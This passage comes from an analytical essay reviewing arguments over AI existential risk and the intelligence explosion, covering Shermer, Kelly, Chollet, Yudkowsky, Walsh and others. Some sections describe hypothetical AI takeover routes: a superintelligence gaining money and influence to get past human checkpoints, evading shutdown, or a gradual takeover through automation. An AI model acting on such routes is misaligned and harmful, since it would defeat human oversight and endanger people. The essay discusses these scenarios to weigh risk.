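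Some of the extra probability also comes from counting outcomes less severe than the extinction Bostrom feared. In one of Sotala's examples, which he called "the wars of the desperate AIs", society contains the attackers, but only after they have done catastrophic damage.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people can abuse lists of routes in the way that Yudkowsky said sceptics abuse lists of stages. If twenty independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. Someone who is reluctant to go below 5% for any route will get about 64%.

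### Safety as a chain

Shermer assumed that the world stays safe unless a series of things all go wrong. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that disaster could come in any of several ways. In that case, safety requires several things to all go right. Developers might need to give an AI the right goals, notice if they have failed, and keep their rivals from releasing something worse. If safety has six independent requirements, each with a probability of 0.8, the chance of safety is 0.26 and the chance of disaster is 0.74.

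Torres had made a smaller version of this argument by comparing human values to a phone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like the person you wanted, and Torres thought that getting 90% of human values right might be no better. The comparison is open to question, since people with somewhat different values often live together peacefully.

Someone could easily find both lists plausible, and would then believe that disaster and safety each have a 26% chance. The two chances must add up to 100%, so at least one estimate is badly wrong. Anyone who starts from one list should write out the other too. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a real disaster may combine the two forms. It might happen if two conditions hold together, or if a third holds alone. The page gives Joseph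 Carlsmith's six-step estimate of 2021 as an example of the conjunctive approach.

Shermer's complaint is fair when someone treats a detailed story as a forecast because every step sounds plausible. Yudkowsky's is fair when a critic includes unnecessary steps or estimates the probability of each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Winfield's list makes both of the critic's mistakes easy to make, but he and Shermer gave no numbers, so we can't tell how much these mistakes affected their judgment.

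### How improbable would be improbable enough?

After the release of ChatGPT, Shermer quoted Winfield's passage again in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* (2024). This time he also argued against the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on people who deny that something is dangerous. He objected that nobody can prove there will be no future harm, that warnings cause needless anxiety, and that pausing AI research could delay life-saving drugs.

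The philosopher Don Howard had raised a related problem after Musk called AI an existential risk in a 2017 speech. Howard argued that treating human extinction as infinitely bad would forbid every innovation, because each carries some tiny risk of an unimagined catastrophe, and even the slightest chance of extinction would outweigh every possible benefit.

Howard was right that this is an absurd way to make decisions. But a risk can be improbable without being tiny. Five steps with even odds give a 3% chance, and a 3% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 250 million expected deaths. Spending money on a risk of that size can be justified without invoking infinite values. A reader who commented on Shermer's column made the same point more modestly, saying that it was worth spending some money to give AI the right goals even if disaster was improbable.

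### The checkpoints argument

A later form of the chain treats each step as a chance for people to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They reconstructed it from articles and interviews, because critics had rarely set it out formally. A dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints:

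- people decide to build it;
- they give up control of the resources it needs;
- they develop a fully automated economy;
- they give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- they fail to shut it down when it becomes a threat.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the disaster, because they have an opportunity to do so at each step. This argument is better than Winfield's in one respect, because it shows where people could act. It also allows for the possibility that superintelligence might be possible and might have harmful goals.

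Swoboda and colleagues agree that people will face important choices, but doubt that checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives would help much. By Bostrom's definition, it would be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets and influence public opinion, and so gain resources without anyone choosing to provide them. This reply is strong if the machine greatly exceeds humans in nearly everything, but weaker for the narrower systems that Sotala described, which people might be able to shut down.

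The checkpoint about the economy comes from a 2023 article by Blake Richards and others, who argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity until machines could run the whole economy, because until then it would depend on people as people depend on plants for oxygen. That dependence could protect people for a long time, but companies automate one task at a time, usually to save money, and no single decision would look like the moment to stop. Sotala's gradual takeover happens this way, with people who know the risk but like the profits.

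The checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". The advice works only if everyone who could build one follows it. If ten developers decide independently and each has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is 35%. A law or treaty that bound all of them could raise that chance considerably.

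Even if every checkpoint exists, it follows only that people could prevent a disaster. To support his claim that AI was not a threat, Shermer needed to show that they probably would. He quoted Schmidt's question about turning the computers off, as did Swoboda and colleagues. In 2023, Schmidt said that AI did pose an existential risk, though he was more worried about people misusing it than about a superintelligence.

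## Kelly's five assumptions, 2017

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, went further than Shermer and argued that the idea of superhuman intelligence was confused. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which the online magazine Backchannel published in April 2017, he listed five assumptions behind the fear of an AI takeover and said that no evidence supported them. He offered five "heresies" in their place, which he thought had more evidence. The table gives both lists in his order and adds what Bostrom's argument requires on each point.

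| | Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim | What Bostrom's argument needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing | A machine that greatly outperforms people, whatever the rate of progress before it |
| 2 | People will make AI a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either | Enough breadth to overcome human opposition |
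| 3 | People can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thought in other materials | Nothing, unless AI comes from brain emulation |
| 4 | Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite | A limit well above the human level |
| 5 | An exploding superintelligence can solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | A machine that can solve the problems involved in taking control |

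Kelly's counter-claims don't quite match the assumptions. The first counter-claim doesn't address the rate of progress, and he answered the first assumption only when he discussed the fourth. The third counter-claim falls short of denying the third assumption, because people can still do things that are expensive. Neither list covers what a machine would want.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy soon published a reply on its blog. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* argues that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's counter-claims were true, since it only has to outperform people. This is right about four of the counter-claims but not the first, because if "smarter than humans" meant nothing, no machine could count as a superintelligence.

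Kelly was less certain than his title suggests. He called a superhuman AI highly unlikely but not impossible, and agreed that engineers should try to give AI human values. He compared the danger to that of an asteroid strike, which he said justifies some spending but shouldn't govern city planning.

### Many dimensions

Kelly mainly objected to the single scale on which Bostrom's book ranks minds from low intelligence to high. He compared it to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every living species descends from the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly thought minds didn't form a ladder either. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns. He expected machines to be better than people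 at some kinds of thinking and worse at others, which would make them different rather than smarter.

CITP treated this as two claims. It left open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but argued that having many dimensions wouldn't make "smarter" meaningless. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league center fielder is far better than the blogger at all three. A mind that is better than another in every dimension is better overall, however the dimensions are weighted. The weights matter only when each mind is better at something. If a person scores 8 for dexterity and 4 for planning, and a machine scores 2 and 9, the person leads 12 to 11 when the two skills count equally, but the machine leads 20 to 16 when planning counts double.

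*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), an April Fools' Day paper, mocked this kind of objection about three weeks before Kelly's essay came out. It offers seven arguments that no machine could be larger than a human, one of which parodies the complaint that intelligence has no single measure. Height, width and weight are different things too, but a large crane exceeds a person in all three. The parody shows that having many dimensions doesn't rule out comparison, though not that any machine will surpass people in every kind of thinking. Kelly predicted that none would, noting that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine can beat an average human at every physical task.

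As Sotala argued, a dangerous machine need not be ahead in everything. In October 2019 Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, answered Kelly with the example of chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but that doesn't protect the chimpanzees. The comparison that matters is in the skills that would decide a conflict. A commenter on the Princeton blog observed that people know the component skills of a center fielder much better than those of intelligence. Nobody has a complete list of the skills that would decide a conflict with machines either, so it is hard to tell which of a machine's weaknesses would protect us.

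In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend a more careful version of Kelly's view. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that any single score depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. They expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, and think this much more likely than a machine that beats people at virtually everything. But they warn critics that a bizarre mistake doesn't disprove outstanding general intelligence, any more than optical illusions disprove it in humans. If they are right, a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may never exist, though a machine could still be dangerous.

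Kelly still describes intelligence as a compound in *Three Modes of Cognition*. He credits large language models with one of its three parts, the reasoning that comes from reading every book ever written. The other two are a sense of the physical world, and continuous memory and learning.

### Trade-offs and materials

Kelly's second argument was that no design can be best at everything. He compared a general-purpose mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the idea that July in an essay he later republished in The Intrinsic Perspective as *Superintelligence is a free lunch*. He asked readers to imagine an organism fitter than every other in every environment. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thought a superintelligence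 was as impossible as this organism, and cited the "no free lunch" theorem about search and learning in support.

The fullest reply to both men is an essay called *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. It concedes that no mind can be best at everything, but argues that many of the trade-offs in human brains come from biology. A larger brain has to fit through the birth canal. Smaller neurons would shorten the distance signals travel, but human neurons are already close to the size at which they start firing at random. Computers don't have these constraints, though they have others. The essay also observes that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which is hard to explain if improving one ability usually harms another.

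The most useful point came from one of Hoel's readers, who noted that improving one ability requires giving up another only at the boundary of what is possible. Humans beat lizards at a huge variety of problems, and a machine could beat humans in the same way if humans are far from that boundary. Neither Kelly nor Hoel showed that humans are close to it. Hoel also argued that specialists would outcompete any generalist, but a generalist can use specialist tools, as a person does with a calculator. Hoel has since conceded that single AI systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

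The trade-offs are a reason to doubt a fast takeoff, but not to think that AI will stop at the human level. A commenter on the essay about organic lunches suggested that if minds are bundles of specialised parts, engineers will have to improve the parts separately. Progress would then be gradual and spread over many systems, as Hanson expected, and one AI would be less likely to race ahead by improving itself. The commenter accepted that machines could still overtake people this way.

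Kelly's third argument was that only something like wet brain tissue could think like a human. He said believers in superintelligence rely on the Church–Turing hypothesis, which he stated as the claim that all computation is equivalent given infinite memory and time. Real computers have neither, so a silicon copy of a brain might run far too slowly to be useful. He added that the closer engineers came to building brain-like tissue, the more likely it was that having a baby would be cheaper.

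He was right that the hypothesis doesn't guarantee speed. But a change of material can make a computation faster as well as slower, as his own example of a calculator that is "a genius in math" shows. His argument raises a reasonable doubt about the brain emulation that Chalmers and Hanson had in mind. It doesn't apply to a machine that gets results in some other way, and Kelly himself thought that the alien thinking of AI would be its main asset.

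### Infinity and exponential growth

Kelly argued that intelligence must have a limit because no physical quantity is infinite. Temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, he wrote, so reason presumably is too. Russell included this among the arguments that "hardly merit refutation". Physicists don't know whether space is finite. Even if Kelly is right that intelligence has a limit, this doesn't undermine Bostrom's argument, because a finite limit can be very high. Another comment on Hoel's essay makes the comparison with speed. Nothing can travel faster than light, but light is about 30 million times as fast as a human sprinter, so machines can still be much faster than people.

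Kelly then asked a better question, which was what evidence there is that humans aren't the limit of intelligence. He had already answered it for arithmetic and memory by citing calculators and search engines. For planning or persuasion, there was only indirect evidence in 2017, such as the biological constraints on brains and Chalmers's point that evolution was unlikely to have stopped at the maximum by chance. Kelly had once found this sort of evidence good enough. In *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he wrote that people could probably make a machine smarter than themselves, and that one might well emerge by 2045.

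Under the same heading, Kelly disputed the first assumption on his list, that AI was improving exponentially. He could find no evidence that its abilities doubled at regular intervals. Only the resources that people put into AI were growing exponentially. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil answered that AI improves by levels. Each new level takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms, and because both were growing exponentially, AI could add levels at a steady rate. For example, if each level needs ten times more computing power, and computing power grows tenfold every six years, AI gains one level every six years. Kurzweil thought only a few levels separated AI from the human neocortex, so he was still comfortable with his forecast of 2029.

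Kelly called this almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion, and he was right that Kurzweil had described diminishing returns. But steady progress can still take AI past the human level, and Good expected an explosion only once machines could do the research themselves, so there was no reason to expect one in 2017. Kelly was also inconsistent. He held that intelligence has no single measure, yet claimed it was not growing exponentially "no matter how you measure it". Whether growth is exponential depends on the measure, as chess ratings show, and researchers had no good measure of general AI ability until years later.

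### Thinkism

Kelly's fifth argument is his best. He used the name "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can find out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because they don't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and researchers still have to check them against reality.

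Most of this passage comes from The Technium, where Kelly responded to a scenario like Yudkowsky's, in which an AI has nanotechnology within days. He asked what would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared, and answered "not much". In 2017 he added that inventing a smarter mind also takes data and trial and error, so an AI couldn't improve itself just by thinking hard.

*Think Twice* (2013), a detailed reply to the earlier post, argues that a superintelligence could get by with less data than people need. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to discover cells, so some discoveries were delayed by the lack of an idea rather than an experiment. The reply also describes a study in which half the participants recognized a portrait of Napoleon that was only six pixels by seven. But they had seen pictures of Napoleon before, whereas a scientist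 studying an unknown process has no remembered picture to compare it with.

*Think Twice* is more persuasive about experiments themselves, which a machine could run faster, design more efficiently, choose better and carry out in parallel. Testing ten drugs that each need a two-year trial would take twenty years one after another, but only two years in parallel. Parallel trials can't shorten the two years, though, and they help less when the design of each trial depends on the result of the one before. If each trial has two possible results, running a sequence of ten all at once would mean preparing 1,023 different trials to cover every possibility. Choosing experiments well could remove many of these, but Kelly had already granted that AI would speed up science significantly, and claimed only that the results wouldn't be instant.

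The argument is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. It makes a takeover within days through newly invented nanotechnology very hard to believe. It is much weaker against hacking, where an AI can test an attack in seconds, and against persuasion, where it can learn from millions of conversations. AI research falls in between, because the experiments run on computers but training a new system can take months. The argument therefore counts against the fastest takeoffs and some routes to power, but it gives no reason to think superintelligence is impossible.

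People who expect AI to change the world quickly have accepted much of the point. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence". In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares intelligence to an air force's pilots, who are of little use once the planes run out. He adds in a footnote, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, that AI will probably keep getting smarter quickly, but that other factors will eventually limit its effect. A participant in that discussion objected that nobody could be confident there was no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair warning against treating today's delays as permanent, but each bottleneck still needs its own solution, and some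 solutions will require experiments.

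## Chollet against the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky's reply, 2017

François Chollet, a Google researcher who created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, was readier than Kelly to believe in superhuman machines. In "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", an essay of November 2017, he allowed that civilization may eventually produce AI more intelligent than any one person. He denied that such an AI could then build a still better one by itself and leave humanity behind. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, reprints the essay's own summary. With the longer passages that critics quoted, it comes to five claims:

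1. Intelligence is specific to a situation. No mind is good at every kind of problem, and engineers can't make one much smarter without also changing its body and surroundings.
2. People's environment limits what they achieve more than their brains do.
3. People with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional power, so a superhuman AI wouldn't either.
4. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. Civilization is already a self-improving system, and no single mind can do its work.
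5. Self-improving systems progress at a roughly linear pace, because each advance creates new bottlenecks and provokes reactions against it.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He said he was judging only whether Chollet's arguments were valid, because a bad argument is still bad even if its conclusion is true. He also conceded that recursive self-improvement is "only one input" to what he now called capability gain, meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further work on its design. This made his position harder to attack, because even a proof that self-improvement always stalls would not rule out fast gains by human engineers.

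### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem, which Hoel had also cited. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems.

Coin flips show why. Suppose all eight possible sequences of three flips are equally likely, and the first two flips were heads. Of the two sequences that remain possible, one ends in heads and the other in tails, so every rule for predicting the third flip will be right half the time. The same is true after a thousand flips. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a well-known version for machine learning, in which every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

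The proof of the no free lunch theorem is sound, but it assumes that every possible sequence is equally likely, which would make the past useless for predicting the future. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under this assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one.

Yudkowsky used Laplace's rule of succession to show what a learner gains by dropping the assumption. The rule supposes that a coin has some fixed tendency to land heads, and that at first every tendency from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives:

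P(next flip is heads) = (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

| Flips seen so far | Chance of heads if all sequences are equally likely | Chance of heads by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 4 heads | 50% | 83% |
| 150 heads, 75 tails | 50% | 67% |
| 1,000 heads | 50% | 99.9% |

If the coin is fair, Laplace's rule gains nothing, but its predictions soon get close to 50%, so it loses very little. The rule also misses patterns in the order of flips. When heads, tails, tails repeats over and over, it settles on a one-third chance of heads for every flip, while a person notices the pattern and predicts each flip almost perfectly. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that favours sequences a short program could produce, would find any pattern with a short enough description, though no real computer could run it. None of these methods beats chance across all possible sequences.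 But in a world with patterns, a person is a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, and Solomonoff induction would be more general than a person.

This refutes Chollet's use of the theorem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same objection more curtly that December in a blog post, *Quickies*, where he called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) granted that the problems that matter in our universe don't fit the theorem's assumption. There is also experimental evidence that real problems have a lot in common. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to neural networks designed to recognize pictures. The networks still learned to make useful predictions, although the images looked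 like nothing in nature.

People still use the theorem against general intelligence, most recently in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). Some versions don't depend on how likely each problem is. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) collects results in which every learner fails at some task that another could master. This limit is real but no more reassuring than Kelly's trade-offs, since a learner may fail at tasks of no practical importance.

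### Octopuses and the Moon

Chollet's milder claim, that human intelligence is specialized for human life, doesn't depend on the theorem. In 2019 he compared human intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can climb Everest and swim across a lake, but would die at once on Venus. Likewise, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest.

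Yudkowsky didn't dispute that people are specialized in this sense. He argued that the human brain solves a much more general problem than the octopus brain does, which is why people have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't. A brain can be specialized and still be much more general than another, so human specialization is no evidence that a machine couldn't be much more general than people.

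Chollet also doubted that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. Yudkowsky thought this was an open empirical question. He suggested that the part of the brain that controls movement might resemble Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which initially estimates a 73% chance of heads. After a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time, that estimate would fall to about 13%. Built-in expectations would slow the brain's learning without preventing it. Even if a brain could never adapt to eight arms, a person at a console could probably learn to steer a robot octopus.

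Chollet's other example was feral children, who grow up without human company and never acquire normal language. Yudkowsky answered that human children have nearly always grown up among people, so evolution did not select for brains that could develop without them, but an engineer might design a mind that could.

Yudkowsky accepted that any learner needs some experience, but objected that Chollet moved from "some" to "a lot" without an argument, when an AI might need three days where a person needs three decades. This is a fair criticism of the essay, but the exchange left open Cegłowski's question about how long an AI would need to grow up.

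### Are brains the bottleneck?

Chollet observed that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges. He thought that circumstances still hold people back more than their brains do. In *François Chollet*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk.

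Crivello also uses Einstein, but to argue the opposite. Many physicists had university posts, better libraries and more colleagues, yet Einstein discovered special relativity while working as a patent clerk. The example can't settle the matter, because the discovery required both his intelligence and the right time. Crivello's evidence from business is more useful. AI companies were offering researchers seven-figure pay packages, which suggests that intelligence was scarce, at least in this field.

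Chollet had claimed that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky found this startling. He imagined AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster in a simulated environment, where they have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He accepted that they would often have to wait for their programs to finish, so AI research might go only 50 times faster. He guessed that making the computers 1,000 times faster while keeping the researchers at normal speed would speed up the research by a factor of 5 at most.

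His figure of 50 implies something about bottlenecks that he didn't spell out. If part of the work speeds up 1,000-fold and the rest doesn't speed up at all, the size of the second part determines the result:

| Share of the work that can't go faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1.9% | 50-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 90% | 1.1-fold |

Yudkowsky was therefore assuming that less than 2% of AI research consists of waiting for things that faster thinking can't speed up. He offered no evidence for this figure, which looks low for a field whose experiments can take weeks. Yet for brains to be no significant bottleneck, the true figure would have to be near the bottom of the table, which is even harder to believe. Yudkowsky's guess also implies that bottlenecks would cancel 95% of an enormous advantage in speed, although the remaining 5% would still fit a year of progress into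 about a week.

### Geniuses and chimpanzees

Chollet argued that if brainpower were decisive, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and "would take over the world". Aaronson replied, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" But none of the three took over the world, and many people with very high IQs achieve little. Boaz Barak, another theoretical computer scientist, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone doesn't usually explain a person's influence, and cited the sad story of the child prodigy William James Sidis.

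Yudkowsky's main reply was that geniuses are too much like everyone else to tell us much about superintelligence. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster. He also couldn't have had much mental machinery that others lack, because complex abilities evolve only when nearly everyone already has most of the parts. If a new ability needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only about one person in 1,000 will have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour any of the genes strongly.

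Yudkowsky then asked why Chollet's argument wouldn't apply to chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzee gains no great power over its surroundings, and an observer who had seen only chimpanzees might conclude that intelligence is of little use. That observer would be wrong to infer that no human could walk on the Moon.

Chollet's inference fails because differences among people can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do. But the chimpanzee comparison doesn't establish that such a mind would be powerful. People reached the Moon with knowledge built up over thousands of years, so the comparison partly supports Chollet, who called a smart human raised in the jungle "but a hairless ape". Still, chimpanzees raised in human homes don't become engineers, so the comparison does show that brains matter as well as culture.

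### One mind against a civilization

Chollet wrote that none of the billions of human brains had ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. He said that civilization as a whole might do so, but that the AIs it produced would be as unable as people are to do it alone. Crivello observes that one could once have used the same argument to prove that nobody would ever run 100 metres in under ten seconds.

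The general principle behind Chollet's argument seemed to Yudkowsky to be that when a civilization has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further. Deep Blue had already refuted this in chess, and in October 2017 DeepMind published a better counterexample, AlphaGo Zero, a new version of its Go program that learned without any human games. MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), also by Yudkowsky, reports that it used a single neural network and four of Google's specialized chips, and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It played better as a result of learning without centuries of human knowledge about the game. No human, not even John von Neumann, could have invented the whole art of Go alone and then beaten the masters.

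Yudkowsky also described a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four strong players. He inferred that human brains combine very inefficiently, so an AI might not need a thousand brains' worth of computing power to outdo a thousand people. That may be true of choosing a chess move, which is hard to divide among many people, but science is easier to divide, and one exceptional scientist would do badly against thousands working together.

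Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero supported his view over Hanson's as well, since one laboratory had got far ahead with a simple design and little help from a wider market. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. This happened without recursive self-improvement, and he concluded that something resembling a fast takeoff didn't need it.

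Yudkowsky made two large qualifications, admitting that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". On Hanson's view that progress consists of many innovations, AlphaGo Zero could simply be one of them. Chollet wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. He also described OpenAI Five, which practised the video game *Dota 2* for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When its makers let the public play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days. He concluded that enough data can produce skill at one task without producing the ability to learn new tasks quickly. In the same paper he proposed a test of that ability, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which later became a standard measure of progress.

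AlphaGo Zero is enough to refute the general principle. Yudkowsky challenged critics to explain why designing AI should differ from Go in this respect. Slow training, which Cegłowski had emphasized, is one possible explanation, since a Go program's games produce a result within moments. Whether this difference is large enough to save Chollet's conclusion again depends on bottlenecks.

### Linear progress

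Chollet claimed that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, and concluded that recursive self-improvement wouldn't either. Yudkowsky replied that world GDP is a counterexample, and he was right. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, though it can sustain this for long only if every input it needs keeps up or people find a substitute.

Chollet thought science was the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. He argued that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history, but he blamed human bureaucracies and didn't expect a single AI to have that problem. Barak, who liked the essay more than he had expected, disagreed with Chollet about science. He thought it had been accelerating because scientists use their discoveries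 to make more discoveries, as when computers help physicists and physics improves computers. He expected this to continue through better tools, and saw no benefit in thinking of algorithms as a new species. He still thought there was a "nontrivial chance" that people would create a technology that eventually destroys them.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Chollet cited a study by Michael Nielsen, who had asked experts to rate the importance of past discoveries and found no upward trend, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially. Chollet inferred that each field becomes exponentially harder as it advances, partly because the easy discoveries are made first and larger groups spend more time communicating. This is a stronger version of Allen and Greaves's complexity brake.

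Suppose Chollet was right, and each discovery takes twice as much research as the one before. If the amount of research doubles every 20 years, scientists will make one discovery every 20 years, which is linear progress. Now suppose that AI researchers are easy to copy, so that the amount of research doubles every year. Progress will still be linear, but 20 times as fast. It would become an explosion only if the discoveries made research double sooner and sooner. Like Hanson's evidence from economic history, the record of human research can't rule that out.

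Chollet's last argument was that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky accused him of the fallacy "bounded, therefore harmless", and gave the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit.

The accusation is only partly fair, because Chollet claimed more than that a limit exists somewhere. He expected new bottlenecks to appear early and keep appearing, which would slow progress long before it reached any physical limit. Yudkowsky repeated that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, and this time he cited the world economy, which kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. But that growth took many people several centuries. His example of a faster way around bottlenecks was again an AI that builds its own molecular machinery, but such an AI would already have overcome the bottlenecks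 in question.

Aaronson thought the essay contained "some valuable critiques" but came nowhere near proving the impossibility claimed in its title, and he found Chollet's certainty as unjustified as Kurzweil's opposite certainty. By 2019, Chollet was describing his argument more modestly. He called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and said he was only questioning a popular story, not trying to prove anything. Yudkowsky's reply does not refute this more modest version of the argument about bottlenecks, because the question he himself had raised in 2013 about the returns on self-improvement was still unanswered.

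## Diminishing returns and limits to computation: Walsh and Felten, 2016–2018

Chollet never said how much bottlenecks would have to slow a self-improving system to prevent an explosion. Two other computer scientists, Toby Walsh in Australia and Ed Felten at Princeton, put the objection in mathematical terms. A more intelligent system should be able to improve itself faster, but if doubling its intelligence lets it improve itself only slightly faster, there will be no explosion.

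### Walsh's six arguments

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that a machine would then redesign itself so well that its intelligence grew exponentially, and he gave six arguments against such an explosion. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist in Louisville, had published a very similar list a year earlier, but thought an explosion more likely than Walsh did. The table gives Yampolskiy's replies from *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017).

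| Walsh's name for it | Argument | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-thinking dog | A dog that thinks faster still can't play chess | Nobody has tried it, and a dog with thousands of years of training might learn |
| Anthropocentric | Human intelligence is nothing special, so passing it need not set anything off | A person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever a computer can, which does make the human level special |
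| Meta-intelligence | Being good at a task is different from being good at improving how you learn it | A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at AI research too |
| Diminishing returns | Early gains are easy, and later ones get smaller | Shrinking gains can still add up without limit |
| Limits of intelligence | Physical or other laws may cap intelligence, perhaps not far above ours | The cap may be too far away to matter |
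| Computational complexity | Some problems grow too fast for any computer, and others have no general solution | A superintelligence doesn't have to solve them |

The reply about the dog is strained. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a better one, taken from Sotala, that a machine might have better mental representations than people as well as more speed. An AI that could already do research would also not be in the dog's position.

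Yampolskiy thought that the meta-intelligence argument was probably the strongest of Walsh's six. Walsh pointed out that neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech but had not improved their own learning algorithm, which people still had to do. This was true in 2016, but it doesn't apply to a system that can do AI research. The progress of such a system depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

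### Gains that shrink

Walsh imagined each generation of AI improving by half as much as the one before. If its intelligence starts at 1, it goes to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and never gets past 2 however many generations follow. Chalmers's example of shrinking percentages works the same way, and *Why AI may not foom* quotes him calling diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to his own argument. Walsh added that the problems may also get harder, as in Allen and Greaves's complexity brake.

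Yampolskiy answered with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose sum eventually exceeds any number even though its terms keep shrinking. This proves that diminishing returns don't always impose a ceiling. But the series needs 12,367 terms to get past 10, so it gives no reason to expect an explosion unless the generations also become much shorter.

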